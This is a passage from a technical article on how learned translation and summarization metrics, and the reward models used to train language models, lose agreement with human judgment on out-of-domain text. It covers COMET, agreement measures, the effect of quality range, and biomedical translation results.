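# How learned quality metrics degrade out of domain, and what that means for reward models

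## Learned metrics, reward models and how their agreement with people is measured

A learned quality metric uses trained parameters to score how good a text is, instead of only counting the words it shares with a human-written version. Researchers use such metrics mostly for machine translation and summarization, where they compare systems far more often than they can pay people to read the outputs. A reward model similarly scores the answers of language models. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its score to pick answers or to train the language model that writes them.

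Learned metrics and reward models are useful because they can score text that nobody has rated. Their agreement with people on rated text is evidence that they will agree on unrated text only to the extent that the two kinds of text are similar. Unrated text that differs from the rated text is out of domain. Translation researchers have checked metrics against new human ratings almost every year since 2007, mainly in the shared tasks of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Reward models have no record of that length, so it is worth asking which of the failures measured in metrics also predict when a reward model stops agreeing with human judgment.

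### Four kinds of metric

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate the scoring task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" They give the translation an example score of 25% and correct it to "We don't speak Italian." The corrected version can serve here as the reference, the human-written translation that a metric compares with the output. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, distinguish four kinds of metric, which compute a score from these sentences in different ways.

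String-based metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference. Ignoring punctuation, the mistranslation shares two of its four words ("don't" and "speak") and one of its three word pairs. The correct translation "Italian isn't a language we speak" also shares half its words, three of six, but no word pairs. A count of words and word pairs therefore ranks it below the sentence that names the wrong language.

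Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore run the output and the reference through a pre-trained language model, which turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and aggregates the similarities, so a synonym now earns credit. But "Spanish" and "Italian" occur in similar contexts and probably have similar vectors, so the worst error in the example may lower the score only slightly. BERTScore uses no human ratings that could correct this.

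Fine-tuned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are pre-trained models trained further on human quality ratings. If raters gave lower scores for wrong names, the metric can learn to do the same. These metrics led WMT's comparisons for years but have done less well in recent ones.

The remaining kind is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) built one, TransRubric, in *Hy-MT3*. Its prompt includes the source, the translation, the instructions and a reference if there is one. The model lists each issue with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. For the Italian sentence, it would presumably list the wrong language and the wrong person.

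String-based metrics have no trained parameters. The other kinds are all learned metrics, but only the fine-tuned ones are trained on a specific, known set of human ratings, which makes them the most similar to reward models.

### COMET, step by step

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is still the usual example of a fine-tuned metric, and WMT listed its 2022 version among the baselines for 2026. The model starts from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pre-trained to fill in masked words in text from many languages. COMET runs the source, the translation and the reference through this encoder separately. Each layer of the encoder produces a vector for every token (a word or part of one). COMET mixes the layers with learned weights and averages over the tokens. This gives three vectors of equal length, s for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference.

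It then joins two of these vectors and four comparisons into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the bars take their absolute difference in the same way. These comparisons help show where the translation differs from the source or the reference. Rei and colleagues left out s itself. Adding it to one version helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and the average gain in those 8 was 0.0009 in Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement defined below.

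Finally, a small feed-forward network, the regressor, turns x into a single number. Training minimizes the mean squared error between that number and the score y that a person gave:

loss = average of (f(s, h, r) − y)²

For the first pass through the data only the regressor changes; after that the encoder changes too, at a lower learning rate.

COMET learns about languages from an enormous body of unrated text and about quality from a much smaller and narrower set of ratings. Rei and colleagues trained one version on 12,000 rated translations of customer-support chats and another on 173,000 translations from information technology and the life sciences, each labelled with the amount of editing a person needed to correct it. According to Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, later versions are trained first on direct assessment ratings and then on MQM ratings, both from WMT.

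### Where the human scores come from

Direct assessment is the simplest way to rate a translation. An annotator reads the translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100. The method is fast, and translators of any level can use it, but according to *Error Span Annotation* it is less reliable than methods that classify errors.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), expert annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and record the error's category, such as accuracy or fluency, and its severity. The score is calculated from these marks, usually by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. An annotator who marks "Spanish" and "I" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one gives the example sentence −11. Scoring varies between projects. Rei and colleagues, for example, also subtracted 10 points for a critical error and scaled the penalty by sentence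 length.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) falls between the two. Annotators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then score the translation themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. The guidance for the 2025 WMT evaluation labelled 0 "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". The 2026 evaluation moved to contrastive ESA, in which annotators see three translations of the same text on screen at once (WMT, 2026).

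All of these scores are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations twice, with different people each time. With three translations on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17, which is still about the distance between neighbouring grades on their scale. For *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for one translation averaged 15.6 points. No metric can match a single person's rating much more closely than people match each other, so low agreement between metrics and people on single sentences is partly due to disagreement among the raters.

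### Reward models

A reward model usually starts from an existing language model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form. The language model takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces an internal vector for the pair. A linear head, which is a list of weights, turns that vector into one number, the reward r(x, y).

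The training data consists of pairs. For each prompt there is an answer y⁺ that a person chose and an answer y⁻ that the person rejected. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which the loss uses as the probability that a person picks y⁺. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the rejected answer is 2 points ahead. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A reward of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and nothing in the loss makes scores for different prompts comparable.

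Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy (the language model being sampled or trained) writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Both methods search for high-scoring answers, and they find some that deserve their scores and others that the reward model overrates.

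Some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one that a metric scores highest, or the one most similar to the other candidates by some metric (minimum Bayes risk decoding). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favor these systems, and the official ranking for WMT's 2025 translation task is based on human ratings.

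A reward model and a fine-tuned metric are much the same. Each is a pre-trained model with a small trained part on top, fitted to a limited set of human judgments, that outputs a single number. Three differences affect how far results about one apply to the other.

Metrics usually learn from ratings and reward models from pairs of better and worse outputs, but metrics can learn from pairs too. Rei and colleagues trained a version of COMET on pairs of translations, and it agreed with people more closely than both versions trained on ratings in seven of eight language pairs with English as the source. More recently, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR*, trained a metric to predict which of two translations is better and by how much.

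The reward models described here score an answer from the prompt and the answer, without a reference. Some translation metrics, such as COMETKiwi, also work without a reference, so they are a closer comparison than metrics that need one.

The tasks also differ in how open-ended they are. A source sentence largely determines what a good translation has to convey, whereas two excellent birthday speeches written for the same request may have hardly a sentence in common. On open-ended tasks, people's choices depend more on taste, and any set of rated answers covers a smaller part of what a policy might write. This is probably the difference that most limits what we can learn about reward models from translation results, since no change to the loss or the inputs removes it.

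### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure agreement at two levels. At the segment level, they check whether the metric and people agree about single outputs, each of which is a sentence or, in recent WMT tests, a longer passage. At the system level, they average each system's scores over a test set and check whether the metric and people agree about which system is better.

Kendall's tau works on pairs. If C is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

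τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The WMT version that Rei and colleagues used counts a tie in the metric's scores as a disagreement. It also leaves out pairs of translations whose direct assessment scores are within 25 points of each other, which removes the hardest comparisons.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a metric and people put in the same order. Without ties, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so accuracy is tau on another scale. WMT used pairwise accuracy for several years at the system level, on the argument that people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. It is coarse, so different metrics can get the same score. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, found that 21 metrics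 had only 11 distinct accuracies on the 2022 English–German data, which had 14 systems to rank.

Their replacement, soft pairwise accuracy, also compares how sure the two verdicts are. For systems i and j, they swap the two systems' labels at random within each sentence, many times over, and record how often the resulting gap in average score is at least as large as the real one. That share is a p-value. Near 0 it means that i is clearly better, near 1 that i is clearly worse, and 0.5 means that the scores cannot separate them. With one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric, the pair contributes

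1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of systems. On the same English–German data it gave 21 metrics 21 different values.

Ties need more care at the segment level because two translations without errors both get an MQM score of 0, while a metric that outputs long decimals hardly ever produces a tie. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposed segment-level accuracy with ties, which treats each comparison as having three possible verdicts: the first translation is better, the second is better, or they are equal. A calibration step sets a threshold below which a difference in metric scores counts as a tie. WMT's 2025 test paired this measure with soft pairwise accuracy. In 2026 the segment-level measure was pairwise difference Pearson, proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed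 on score differences between translations of the same source instead of on raw scores.

The two levels can come apart completely. Suppose systems A and B each translate four sentences:

| Sentence | People, A | People, B | Metric, A | Metric, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| 3 | 85 | 80 | 72 | 75 |
| 4 | 85 | 70 | 90 | 59 |
| Average | 85 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

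System A has the higher average in both the human ratings and the metric scores, so system-level pairwise accuracy is 100%. People rate A higher on all four sentences, but the metric scores A higher on only one. Segment-level accuracy is therefore 25%, and tau is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, below the 0 expected from random guessing.

Soft pairwise accuracy reveals the problem here only because the test is so small. There are 16 ways to swap labels over four sentences. For the human scores, only the true labelling gives a gap as large as the real one (p = 0.06). For the metric, half of the labellings do (p = 0.5), because its preference depends entirely on sentence 4. Soft pairwise accuracy is therefore about 0.56. If the same pattern were repeated over 400 sentences, both p-values would fall almost to 0 and soft pairwise accuracy would rise to nearly 1, even though the metric would still get three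 out of four comparisons wrong.

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held out from training, which is the share of pairs where it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Razin and colleagues give half credit for ties. Guessing gives 50%. This segment-level measure is appropriate because best-of-n selection compares answers to a single prompt, so scoring errors don't average out as they can over a test set. A metric's good record at ranking systems is therefore weak evidence about how a similar model would perform as a reward model.

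### Five ways to be out of domain

New data can differ from the rated training data in five respects, often in several at once:

- Range of quality: the outputs are all about equally good, or better than most of those that people rated.
- Subject matter: the text concerns an unfamiliar field, such as medicine for a metric trained on ratings of news.
- Language: the ratings include few or no examples in the language at hand.
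- Kind of system: the outputs come from a new type of model, with errors that the rated systems seldom made.
- Optimization against the score: someone has selected the outputs, or trained the system behind them, to score well.

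## Why agreement falls when all the outputs are about equally good

When the outputs in a test differ little in quality, a metric's agreement with people falls even if its errors are no larger than before. Outputs in a new domain often differ less in quality, for example because a stronger system wrote them and produced fewer bad ones. A low correlation on new text can therefore mean that the metric got worse or only that the test got harder.

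### The same metric on a harder test

Suppose each output has a true quality q. The metric gives it the score m = q + e, where e is the metric's error, and a person gives it the score h = q + u, where u is the noise in the rating. If e and u are unrelated to q and to each other, the two scores have only q in common, so their covariance is var(q) and

corr(m, h) = var(q) / √[(var(q) + var(e)) × (var(q) + var(u))]

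Let both error variances be 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 2, var(q) is 4 and the correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If the standard deviation is 0.5, var(q) is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

Pairwise accuracy follows from the same numbers. Take two outputs and subtract the scores of one from the scores of the other. This doubles the covariance and both variances, so the differences have the same correlation, ρ, as the scores. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, the metric and the person put the pair in the same order with probability

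1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Standard deviation of quality | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 56% | 0.13 |

The metric is the same in every row. The raters cause part of the fall in agreement. In the bottom row, even a metric with no error would reach a correlation of only 0.45 and an accuracy of 65%.

Test designers influence how widely the outputs range in quality, sometimes on purpose. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe a benchmark whose designers included models trained for only 250 steps to make sure that the summaries differed in quality. Lavie and colleagues explain that the organizers of WMT's 2025 test collected human ratings only for the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. That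 is a sensible use of a rating budget, but it probably raises agreement above what a random sample would give. The quality range also varies by language. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) attributes some of its uneven results to English–Czech systems being consistently strong, while translation quality varies more for Icelandic, Zulu and Hausa.

Pooling different source sentences also widens the range, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. DiIanni and Deutsch give an example from WMT's 2024 English–German data, where one metric uses only the source sentence and so gives every translation of it the same score. Across all sentences together, this metric's correlation with human scores was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for BLEU, but among translations of the same sentence it was 0.

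### A dispute about summaries

In summarization, researchers disagreed over whether metrics have a special problem with good outputs. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) noted that the available human ratings came from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conferences (TAC), and that later systems had overtaken the best ones there. He studied five metrics, most of them based on word overlap and one trained on human ratings. To get better summaries than the old systems had written, he used a genetic algorithm to assemble summaries that would score well on each metric in turn. He kept those that beat LexRank, a standard baseline, on at least one metric, which left about 102 per topic.

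On the summaries that people had rated, the metrics largely agreed. ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both use word pairs, had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 on these summaries but 0.28 on the high-scoring ones. For ROUGE-L and JS-2, it fell from 0.49 to −0.27. Peyrard had no human ratings for the high-scoring summaries, so he could conclude that some of the metrics must be wrong about them, but not which ones.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, replied that any narrow range would have given the same result. They took summaries from Peyrard's set, added others for news articles, and divided each document's range of scores into three parts of equal width. These are some of their values of Kendall's tau on the TAC data:

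| Pair of metrics | Whole range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore and MoverScore | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

For 14 of the 15 pairs of metrics, agreement was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the bottom third. On the news data, agreement was lowest in the top third for eight pairs and in the bottom third for the other seven. The formula gives this result if a second metric's error replaces the rater's noise.

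Peyrard considered this explanation and rejected it, because his high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores and the human-rated ones only 35%. But most of his summaries could still have had similar scores, just above the baseline, because the width of a range depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

As further evidence, he took all the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric and calculated what share of them beat it on every metric. The share fell quickly as the given summary got better. Bhandari and colleagues objected that it would fall whatever the metrics measured, and checked this by replacing the scores with random numbers. A calculation supports their objection. With five unrelated random scores between 0 and 1, the share is 59% for a summary that scores 0.1 on everything and 3% for one that scores 0.5 on everything.

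A narrow range does not explain the several negative correlations Peyrard found, because in the formula a smaller var(q) moves the correlation towards 0 but never below it. The negative values probably result from how he chose the summaries. Each had to beat the baseline on only one metric, so a summary with a poor ROUGE-L score was included only if it did well on another metric. This selection alone lowers the correlations between metrics. Bhandari and colleagues introduced a similar effect by sorting summaries by their average score, since if two summaries have the same average, one can score higher on one metric only by scoring lower on another. They also averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which leaves out many values near 0.

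Bhandari and colleagues were right that Peyrard's evidence doesn't show the metrics to be especially weak on high-scoring summaries. His practical complaint still holds, because researchers compare summaries of similar quality and the metrics disagree about those. We can't tell from either paper how far any metric's agreement with people fell.

### Outlier systems and close systems

The same worry had already arisen from human ratings of whole translation systems. In WMT's 2019 results, correlations between metrics and human ratings fell towards 0 or below for seven of 18 language pairs as the organizers narrowed the comparison to the four best systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined these results by moving a window of four or eight systems from the worst to the best, and found no consistent trend in the correlations as quality rose. For German–English,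 BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four.

Four systems are too few to give a reliable correlation. If two sets of normally distributed scores are unrelated, a correlation computed from four pairs is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Mathur and colleagues concluded that WMT's data, which typically covers 10 to 15 systems per language pair, was not enough to determine whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

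They had firmer results about outliers. One terrible system greatly widens the range of quality, and almost any metric can spot it. To find outliers, they divided each system's distance from the median human score by the typical distance, and removed systems where the result was above 2.5. For English–Kazakh, removing two of 11 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. For English–German, YiSi-2, which compares the translation directly with the source, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 when two of 22 systems were removed, so its high correlation had come entirely from those two. Outliers can also lower a correlation. YiSi-2 overrated a bad Gujarati–English system, and removing that system raised its correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

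Developers usually need a metric to judge whether a small change helped. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that new summarization systems beat earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on average. They then calculated Kendall's tau only for pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, using two human-rated collections, SummEval and REALSumm (Bhandari et al.). On SummEval, ROUGE's tau was 0.45 for all pairs but 0.08 for these close pairs. On REALSumm, it dropped from 0.73 to 0.0. BERTScore's tau fell less on SummEval, from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

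The estimates for close pairs are rough. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, of which about 24 were this close. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE and the raters agreed on about 13 of those pairs and disagreed on 11. Deutsch and colleagues doubted that there were enough human ratings for a definite conclusion.

The pairs were also chosen by ROUGE's own scores, which lowers agreement for any metric, however good. For example, the metric in the top row of the first table has a correlation of 0.80. A person agrees with its ordering of two outputs 90% of the time when their scores differ by 3 points, but 58% of the time when they differ by half a point. The ROUGE result is therefore a reason to be wary of half-point gains, but it doesn't show that ROUGE's errors are larger on modern systems.

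### Good translations of the same sentence

Segment-level tests have far more data. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, used the English–German translations from WMT's 2023 test, which experts had scored with MQM. For each source text, they calculated the rank correlation between a metric's scores and the human scores, then averaged over texts. They did this once for all translations and once for texts where no translation had a major error. The last column is the second correlation as a share of the first:

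| Metric | Kind | All translations | No major errors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | string-based | 0.27 | 0.14 | 51% |
| BLEU | string-based | 0.30 | 0.15 | 48% |
| BERTScore | embedding-based | 0.33 | 0.13 | 41% |
| COMET | fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.20 | 44% |
| BLEURT | fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.22 | 49% |
| MetricX-23 | fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.30 | 67% |
| xCOMET-XXL | fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.33 | 68% |
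| GEMBA-MQM | LLM judge | 0.46 | 0.37 | 80% |

Every metric agreed less with human ratings, including those not trained on them, so most of the fall probably comes from the narrower range of quality. But the narrower range cannot explain why COMET fell to 0.20 and GEMBA-MQM only to 0.37 when they had started with equal agreement. Both scored the same translations against the same ratings, so their agreement should have stayed equal if their errors had stayed constant.

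Ties may account for some of the difference. Error-free translations tie under MQM. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, can reproduce the tie by finding no errors in either translation, but COMET almost never reproduces it. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether metrics gave error-free translations a score of at least 0.99 out of 1. COMET and BLEURT failed, and GEMBA-MQM had the best balance of precision and recall.

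*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check of the formula on newer translation systems. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, and specialists scored the results on a scale up to 100, using a version of MQM. The 30 translations of a philosophical work averaged 95.2 with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the correlations of seven metrics with the specialists' scores all fell between −0.10 and 0.13. The 30 translations of a work on drugs averaged 79.9 with a standard deviation of 26.2, and the correlation was 0.85 for BERTScore and 0.62 for COMET.

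If the specialists' scores contain no noise, a correlation of 0.85 when those scores have a standard deviation of 26.2 implies that BERTScore's errors have a standard deviation of about 16 points on the same scale. When the scores' standard deviation is only 4.8, errors of that size give a correlation of 0.28. The same calculation for COMET gives 0.14. The observed correlations were −0.10 and −0.07, but with 30 translations the standard error is about 0.2, so the narrow range of scores could account for most or all of the fall. This is a loose test because the two works also differ in subject and in the number of references.

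The high correlations on the drug text are less reassuring than they look. Two passages full of rare ingredient names produced most of the variation in quality. COMET gave 73 out of 100 to a translation that the specialists scored 0. On average, it scored those two passages only 4.8 points lower than the rest of the work, while the specialists scored them 56.7 points lower. Correlation ignores scale, so it can be high when a metric ranks the worst translations last but still gives them scores that look acceptable.

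WMT changed its segment-level measure in 2026, which partly addresses the problem of close scores. DiIanni and Deutsch object to rank-based measures because these count a trivial difference as heavily as a large one. On WMT's 2023 English–German data, they treated two further rounds of human ratings as metrics. Segment-level accuracy with ties ranked these human ratings fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. Pairwise difference Pearson, which gives large differences more weight, ranked them first and second. But it is still a correlation and rises with the quality range, so a high value is mainly evidence of agreement on translations that differ a lot in quality.

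### Reward models and better policies

As a policy improves, the reward model that scores it has the same problem. Bad answers become rarer, so two answers to one prompt tend to be closer in quality. For many everyday requests, a strong policy's answers are all acceptable, though it may still solve a hard mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, as in the first table. If the quality of the policy's answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 2, the reward model picks the better of two answers 85% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it does so 65% of the time. In best-of-n selection with 16 answers, perfect selection would gain 3.5 points over a random answer in the first case and 0.9 in the second, while the reward model gains 3.2 and 0.4. Its errors are the same size in both cases, but in the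 second it delivers less than half of the available improvement.

Accuracy on a benchmark of easy pairs therefore overstates how useful the reward model will be. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns more generally that accuracy on pairs from sources other than the current policy may be misleading, because the reward model scores only that policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

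In the extreme case, two answers are equally good but the reward model still scores them differently. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example of two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which received rewards of 7.719 and 7.469. One method of improving reward models trains them on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring one. Training on this pair could widen the gap only by rewarding differences in wording.

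Ordinary accuracy can miss such errors because benchmarks mostly contain pairs with a clear winner. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) splits accuracy into discriminative ability, which concerns answers that differ in quality, and specificity, which concerns answers that don't. It assumes that people can't perceive differences below a certain size. A reward model could then rank every noticeably different pair correctly and still assign arbitrary score differences to answers that people find equal. A policy trained on its scores would learn from those differences too.

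### Telling a worse metric from a harder test

One check is to compare the metric with an untrained baseline, such as chrF, on the same outputs and ratings. The raters' noise affects both equally and cancels when one correlation is divided by the other:

corr(metric) / corr(baseline) = √[(var(q) + var(e of baseline)) / (var(q) + var(e of metric))]

If the metric's error variance is 1 and the baseline's is 4, their correlations are 0.80 and 0.63 when quality has a standard deviation of 2, a ratio of 1.3. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.11, a ratio of 1.8. A narrower range of quality thus increases the better metric's relative lead. If that lead falls instead, either the metric's errors have grown or the baseline's have shrunk.

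Agrawal and colleagues compared metrics before and after excluding translations with major errors. The ratio of MetricX-23's correlation to chrF's rose from 1.7 to 2.2, as it should if only the range of quality changed. The same ratio for COMET fell from 1.7 to 1.5, which suggests a real loss of accuracy. But COMET's lead over BERTScore grew slightly, so the evidence for that loss is weak.

WMT's 2025 results are harder to explain by a narrow range of quality. Averaged over 14 language pairs, segment-level accuracy was 0.554 for chrF and 0.539 for the 2022 version of COMET. On the 2024 English–German data, COMET had led by 0.482 to 0.431. A narrow range can bring both metrics closer to chance, but it shouldn't make the better one score lower. The two years differ in languages, text length and difficulty, and Lavie and colleagues say the reversal needs further analysis. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues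 used a comparison with untrained metrics to study biomedical text.

Baselines can also fail. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* reports that ROUGE's default settings discard Cyrillic letters, which makes it useless for Ukrainian. Any metric would look good compared with it. Using several different kinds of baseline reduces this risk.

The other check is to estimate the error variance directly, which requires two independent human scores for each output. The correlation between the two raters is var(q) / (var(q) + var(u)). Dividing the metric's correlation with one rater by the square root of this number removes the raters' noise and gives its correlation with true quality, R. The metric's error variance, in units of quality, is then

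var(e) = var(q) × (1/R² − 1)

In the first table's top row, the raters' correlation with each other is 0.80, so R² is 0.80 and var(e) is 4 × 0.25 = 1. In the bottom row, the correlation is 0.20, so R² is 0.20 and var(e) is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The error variance is the same in both rows, so a researcher could tell that the metric had not changed. WMT's 2025 data would allow this calculation for the 14 language pairs with ESA scores, because each translation has two of them.

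The method depends on the raters making independent errors. If both overrate fluent but inaccurate text, their shared error counts as quality, and a metric that makes the same error will seem more accurate than it is. The estimate also becomes unstable when the range of quality is very narrow, because the raters' correlation is then close to 0 and small sampling errors in it change the result greatly.

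## Unfamiliar subject matter: fine-tuned translation metrics on biomedical text

For years, most of the ratings used to train fine-tuned metrics were of translated news. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) tested whether such metrics also work on other text by comparing metrics on news, social media, e-commerce and conversations. They concluded that fine-tuned metrics are "not only better, but also robust to different domains".

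Their evidence was a ranking of the metrics in each domain, with fine-tuned metrics generally above BLEU and chrF. A ranking doesn't show how far ahead a metric is, so a metric's lead could shrink to almost nothing without changing the ranking. Zouhar and colleagues measured the size of the lead on abstracts of biomedical papers.

### Expert ratings of biomedical abstracts

The translations came from 21 participants in WMT's 2021 biomedical task and covered 11 language pairs. Zouhar and colleagues commissioned new references because non-native speakers or translation software might have written the originals. A second group of linguists marked errors in the new references, and a third group corrected them. Then 46 linguists with experience of biomedical text scored the translations with MQM, producing about 25,000 segment ratings.

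To check that the text was unfamiliar, they calculated how much vocabulary it shares with each of WMT's four domains. If A and B are the sets of words in two domains, the overlap is

|A∩B| / min(|A|, |B|)

which is the share of the smaller vocabulary that also occurs in the larger one. Biomedical text had an average overlap of 0.436 with the WMT domains, while those domains had averages between 0.486 and 0.582 with each other. This is a modest difference. News shares slightly more of its vocabulary with biomedical text (0.359) than with e-commerce (0.349).

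The raters' marks differ more than the vocabulary does:

| | WMT 2022 | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Segments without errors | 45% | 72% |
| Average score of segments with errors | −4.1 | −7.6 |
| Errors marked major or critical | 26% | 52% |
| Errors of fluency | 47% | 66% |
| Errors of accuracy | 44% | 18% |

### A smaller lead over string-based metrics

Raw correlations aren't comparable here, because the two sets of ratings come from different people and differ in quality range and in the share of perfect scores. Zouhar and colleagues therefore used an untrained baseline, the average Kendall's tau of BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. This average was 0.142 on WMT text and 0.168 on biomedical text. A metric's lead is its own tau minus the baseline:

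| Metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *String-based* | | | | |
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 | | |
| chrF | 0.151 | 0.192 | | |
| TER | 0.140 | 0.100 | | |
| *Pre-trained, no human ratings* | | | | |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Prism, with source only | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
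| *Fine-tuned* | | | | |
| COMET 2021, direct assessment | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET 2022 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| UniTE | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| *LLM judge* | | | | |
| GEMBA | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

Prism scores a translation by how probable a pre-trained translation model finds it, given the reference or the source.

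All seven fine-tuned metrics in the study agreed less with people on biomedical text, and their average lead fell from 0.145 to 0.051. (The table leaves out two of the seven, which are smaller or reference-free versions of COMET.) Five of the six metrics that used neither ratings nor prompts agreed more with people on biomedical text. The leads of BERTScore and Prism with a reference hardly changed, while Prism with only the source gained a great deal.

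The version of COMET trained on direct assessment still had the highest tau of any metric tested on biomedical text, so a developer of medical translation software with no ratings of their own would have had good reason to use it. But the evidence for choosing it over BLEU was much weaker than WMT's results suggested.

The LLM judge lost its whole lead on biomedical text. Zouhar and colleagues couldn't tell whether this text was out of domain for the underlying model, because the model's training data is not public.

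### Why COMET falls short

Of the two 2021 versions of COMET, the one with MQM training did better on WMT text than the one trained only on direct assessment, but worse on biomedical text. One possible explanation is that COMET first learns to score translations of all kinds, then loses some of this ability as it specializes in WMT's ratings.

Zouhar and colleagues tested this by retraining COMET with between zero and eight passes through WMT's direct assessment ratings, followed by between zero and eight passes through its MQM ratings. Some of the results:

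| Training | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 1 pass, direct assessment | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| 1 pass, direct assessment, then 1 pass, MQM | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| 1 pass, direct assessment, then 8 passes, MQM | 0.323 | 0.270 |

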